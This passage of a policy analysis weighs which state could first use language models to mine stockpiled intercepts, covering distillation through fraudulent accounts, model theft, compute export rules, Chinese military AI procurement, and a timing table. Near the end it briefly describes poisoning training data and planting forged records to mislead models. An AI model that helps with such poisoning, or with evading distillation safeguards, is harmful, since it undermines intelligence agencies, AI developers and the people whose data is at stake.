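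The lead matters more when a model has to work for hours without help. Following a name through thousands of records is probably more like rewriting a program than answering a school mathematics question, though no public test measures it directly. The leading models remain well ahead at hacking, which brings in new data. Finding flaws in encryption may depend most on having the most advanced models, since American companies found the weaknesses they disclosed in December while testing unreleased models. A lead of a few months could therefore decide who opens an encrypted archive first, but make little difference to who can read an ordinary phone call.

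### Copying and theft of models

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one, is a standard technique, but American companies forbid or restrict its use to build competing models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capabilities into those it develops itself and those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. The derived capabilities could shrink if American companies guarded their models better.

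The largest published count is in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), which cites Anthropic's public statement that four Chinese companies had made at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 28 million of these exchanges, made in just over six weeks, to operators linked to Alibaba. When a new Claude model came out, the Chinese company MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts.

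It is less clear how much this copying helped. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes an American official who considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, data and model design also mattered. DeepSeek, which came closest to the American frontier in January 2025, accounts for only 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic counted, but these counts do not settle the question because they cover different periods and only Anthropic's models.

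Copying a single skill takes far less work than matching a whole model. AsiaOne reports that researchers in Shanghai chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. An agency that wanted a model to rank intercepts by importance could use the same method, but it would have to make up its examples or choose public ones, because it could hardly send real intercepts to an American company.

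Safeguards against distillation have started to work, which is partly why GLM-5.5 is late. They also push developers to copy other companies' models instead. Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot changed its sources as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

Stealing a model would close the gap at once. GLM-5.5 is to have roughly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size fills 3 terabytes, which a gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in less than seven hours. The thief would need enough chips to run the model and wouldn't get the next version or the staff who could build it, but one version is enough to read an archive. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for China's benefit, so insiders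 are a danger as well as hackers.

A mathematical discovery is even easier to steal, because a description of it might fit in a short document. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials fear China could take the cryptographic work, and that fear is reasonable for this reason. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they are adding safeguards so the models do not help others develop such attacks.

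### How much computing power a rival needs

A US rule of November 2026 restricts how much computing power foreign data centres with American chips may offer to Chinese companies. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), suppliers need an export licence if a data centre provides these companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly crucial to developing Kimi K3.

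Training a frontier model takes far more than 750 chips, but at the speeds assumed earlier, that many would transcribe 200 million hours of calls in about eight weeks and read the transcripts in a little over a week. No Chinese agency would send its intercepts to a rented data centre in Malaysia, but it can surely find 750 suitable chips at home. Export controls can therefore delay China's next model without preventing its agencies from applying the present one to everything they hold.

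Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how companies with less computing power try to use it more efficiently. It cites DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation. But a shortage of computing power matters more when the task requires an enormous amount of it. In the earlier decryption example, a rival with the same method and a tenth of the chips could open 2,700 sessions a year instead of 27,000, and would have to choose them more carefully.

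### What China has taken, and what it cannot get

China's best-known haul of American data is more than eleven years old. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's staff records, announced that hackers had stolen the background investigation files of 21.5 million people, with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed China, which denied that its government was responsible. The files include security clearance applications, which list applicants' relatives, foreign contacts, past addresses, debts and drug use. If this information has a half-life of ten years, the hypothetical figure used for spy networks, it still has nearly half its value.

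The stolen files can also identify people who are missing from them. The CIA kept its own clearance records, so an American in an embassy who claimed to be an ordinary diplomat but was not in the files might be an intelligence officer. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the Beijing embassy as a precaution.

In 2024 American officials disclosed that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into the country's phone companies. That December, Anne Neuberger, then at the White House, said that the group had breached nine American companies, obtained the call records of a large number of people, many of them around Washington, and collected the calls and texts of fewer than 100. The hackers also reached the systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. China could use this access to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. By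 August 2025 the FBI was saying that the group had hit at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. China denies involvement.

The data China is known to have taken contains much more about who people are and whom they call than about what they said. AI would therefore be more useful for combining these datasets than for transcribing conversations. A model could take a name from the personnel files, find the person's phone number in purchased data, and use the call records to list everyone the person spoke to in the weeks before a negotiation. Analysts in 2015 could have done this for a few hundred officials, while a model could try it for all 21.5 million people, though many of the links it found would be false.

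China must also have a large collection of its own intercepts, about which almost nothing is public. A better model cannot give it intercepts that only other countries collected. Suppose the NSA tapped a cable in 2019 and a Chinese agency did not. If both agencies get identical models in 2027, only the NSA can search the 2019 calls from that cable. A new tap in 2027 would collect only new calls. Likewise, the NSA cannot search calls that only China recorded.

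#### Stealing the stockpile itself

A rival could still steal the leader's collection, and processing makes that easier because it produces smaller files. The archive of Israeli military data in the Netherlands filled 11,500 terabytes. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about three and a half months, and somebody would probably notice. If the archive really held 200 million hours of calls, the transcripts would fill about 12 terabytes. The same line could copy those in under three hours, and a short list of what the models had flagged would fit on a memory stick.

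An agency that reads its whole backlog produces results far more attractive to a spy than the original tapes. It can split those results between systems and limit how much anyone may copy, but analysts will then miss some links between items held in separate compartments.

### Chinese military and police use of language models

Procurement records are the best public evidence of what Chinese security bodies want from AI, because they describe what somebody intended to buy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024 for systems covering command, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports later requests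 to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition. CSET adds that many of these models were trained on US-designed chips.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that PLA experts want to build DeepSeek into the whole chain from surveillance to command, although the military is still debating how far to go. The PLA's outline for joint operations, in trial use since 2020, already stressed combining information from many sources. Chinese planners see AI as a way to combine satellite data, cyber intelligence and intercepted communications, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*.

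Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes a patent application that comes close to the use of stored intercepts. In December 2024, a state-owned Chinese defence research institute proposed training a military language model on signals intelligence, reports from spies, imagery and open sources, and said the model could support every phase of intelligence work. Israel's Unit 8200 was training its Arabic model at about the same time, so neither country was alone in having the idea. Recorded Future (2025) also reports that a Chinese contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence.

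Patent applications describe designs and requests for bids show what an agency wants, but neither proves that a system works or that analysts use it. Hardware such as the armoured vehicle running DeepSeek that Taipei Times (2025) described has received more publicity, but it doesn't help in judging what China does with old messages. Still, the records make it hard to argue that China's security services have overlooked the opportunity, because they were asking for such tools before most of the American statements on the subject.

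### Which side can use what it has

Chinese agencies face fewer legal obstacles. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to support intelligence work, and no independent court is known to review what the agencies collect abroad. Using the half-life given earlier, if a Chinese agency has kept 20 years of unread messages, they are worth about twice as much for finding spy networks as the six years of messages that the NSA may keep under Section 702. Outsiders cannot confirm that any Chinese agency had the foresight and storage to keep everything for that long.

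Agencies may not share data even when the law allows it. American agencies have long had this problem, and CSIS complained around 2020 that differences in how the agencies label and govern their data kept AI users from records they needed. In China, the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Public Security and the armed forces all collect intelligence. The PLA put its space, cyber and electronic units into a single Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015 and broke it up in April 2024, which suggests its leaders were unhappy with how it worked.

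China's military spreads its AI purchases across many suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in two years. More than three quarters of those organisations won only one contract, though state-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the military still won the most. Many small contracts can mean healthy competition or hundreds of systems that cannot exchange records, and the contract notices alone do not show which.

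The evidence on skills is mixed. Ding found in 2023 that China was weak at spreading technology, but that was before Chinese companies began giving away models that anyone can adapt. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 versions that developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Many of those developers are outside China, but an agency needs to adapt ready-made models in the same way to use them on its intercepts. American agencies can draw on the companies that build the best models, as long as the two sides stay on good terms.

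Someone still has to report the findings to the leader, and an official who fears for his job may soften an unwelcome one, however good the model behind it. Xi Jinping has removed many of China's most senior officers since 2023, which probably discourages frankness. The United States has this problem too. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence dismissed the two heads of the National Intelligence Council, weeks after it produced an assessment that contradicted the president's claims about a Venezuelan gang. These are impressions from a few public cases, which aren't enough to rank countries on this problem.

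#### Russia

Russia has no AI company near the frontier, but it can download Chinese open-weight models. It therefore trails the frontier by about as long as those models do, plus the time its agencies take to install them. Reading an archive takes few enough chips that sanctions should not prevent it.

Russia's data may be better than its technology. A 2016 law makes Russian phone companies store the content of calls and messages for up to six months and metadata for three years, and the security service has direct access to their networks. Russian intelligence broke into at least nine US federal agencies in 2020 through a software update from the company SolarWinds. In 2024 Russian state media published a recording of German air force officers discussing cruise missiles for Ukraine, so at least some of Russia's interception works. The weak point seems to be reporting to leaders. Three days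 before the invasion of Ukraine, President Putin berated the head of his foreign intelligence service on television for giving the wrong answer.

### Who finishes first

Suppose the leader needs three months to process its stockpile, and the rival gets an equally good model eight months after the leader does. The leader finishes in month 3, five months before the rival can start. If the rival works just as fast, it finishes in month 11.

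The eight-month figure matches CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4, and the three-month figure is invented. The table shows what share of its stockpile the leader has read by the time the rival starts, for different values of both figures.

| Time the leader needs | Rival 2 months behind | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 8 months behind | Rival 14 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
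| 3 months | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 17% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 years | 6% | 11% | 22% | 39% |

Machine reading takes weeks, so the first two rows fit transcription and a first search. The last two fit better if people have to check and investigate what the models find. Good triage helps a slow leader because the leader starts with the most promising material. If half of the important messages are in the first tenth of the pile, a leader that needs three years to get through the pile will have seen half of them by the time a rival four months behind begins.

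These lags measure the time between model releases, but analysts can only start when a model reaches them. If the leader takes nine months to approve a model for its classified network and the rival takes three, a lag of eight months shrinks to two (8 + 3 − 9). With a lag of four months, the rival starts first. An American lead in models could disappear this way without any progress in China.

#### What catching up restores

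In the earlier example of two states with informants in each other's governments, the leader arrests the rival's informants in month 3 of this timetable, and the rival makes its own discoveries in month 11. The rival then has the leader's secrets, but it does not get its informants back.

The leader's gain is nevertheless smaller than the arrests suggest. Once it knows what such a search can find, it should bring its own informants out before month 11, which ends their reporting. By the end of the year, both networks are gone. The leader has had up to eight more months of reporting, its people are safe, and it could start recruiting replacements sooner. The effects may last for decades if it used those months to stop a weapons programme or win a treaty, but the head start made little difference if nobody acted on the reports.

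The rival can also react before its models match the leader's. It may not know which of its messages the leader intercepted, but its foreign ministry has copies of the cables it sent and knows which ones went over insecure lines. The ministry can have an ordinary model read those cables and list the people and plans they expose. Phone calls are harder to review because callers seldom kept recordings. A state that reviews its cables early could withdraw some informants before the leader finds them, although a sudden departure might draw attention.

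The two stockpiles may not be equal, so a rival that arrives eight months late with a much richer archive may learn more than the leader did. The example shows who learns first, but the value of what each side learns depends on what it recorded years ago.

### Countermeasures

A state that suspects a rival is reading its messages can change its encryption, stop using the affected lines, or fill them with false traffic, but these measures protect only future messages.

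Avoiding communications that can be intercepted is effective but has drawbacks. Hamas's planners reportedly used wired telephones in the tunnels under Gaza for two years before the October 2023 attack, which kept their conversations away from Israeli interception. A small group can work this way, but a foreign ministry with embassies in 150 countries can't, because its diplomats would have to make decisions without information they need. A sudden drop in calls also shows up in metadata, and an analyst may ask why ten officials all stopped phoning in the same week.

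Decoys suit larger organisations. Recorded Future judges that the PLA is probably worried about foreign services using generative AI to produce convincing false material, and notes that China could do the same. The sender has to keep decoys separate from real messages, or its own staff will act on the decoys.

Rivals can undermine the use of an old archive by sabotaging it or by planting misleading new records. CSIS warned that AI could help adversaries break into collection systems to destroy data or plant false examples in training material. New forgeries can also lead a model to misread old intercepts, because it uses newer records to interpret them. If a 2019 call mentions "the engineer", a forged personnel file planted in 2027 could lead a model to the wrong man, even though nobody has altered the recording. An agency can protect itself by noting when it obtained each record and testing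 whether a conclusion holds without the recent ones.

Deletion rules can make an agency destroy old intercepts that the target has no way to erase. If a foreign ministry's messages became unreadable to the NSA at the end of 2026, the NSA would have until March 2032 to delete the last of its unreviewed Section 702 messages from before the change, unless an exception applied. A Chinese agency that lost access to an American target on the same day could keep searching its stored messages indefinitely.
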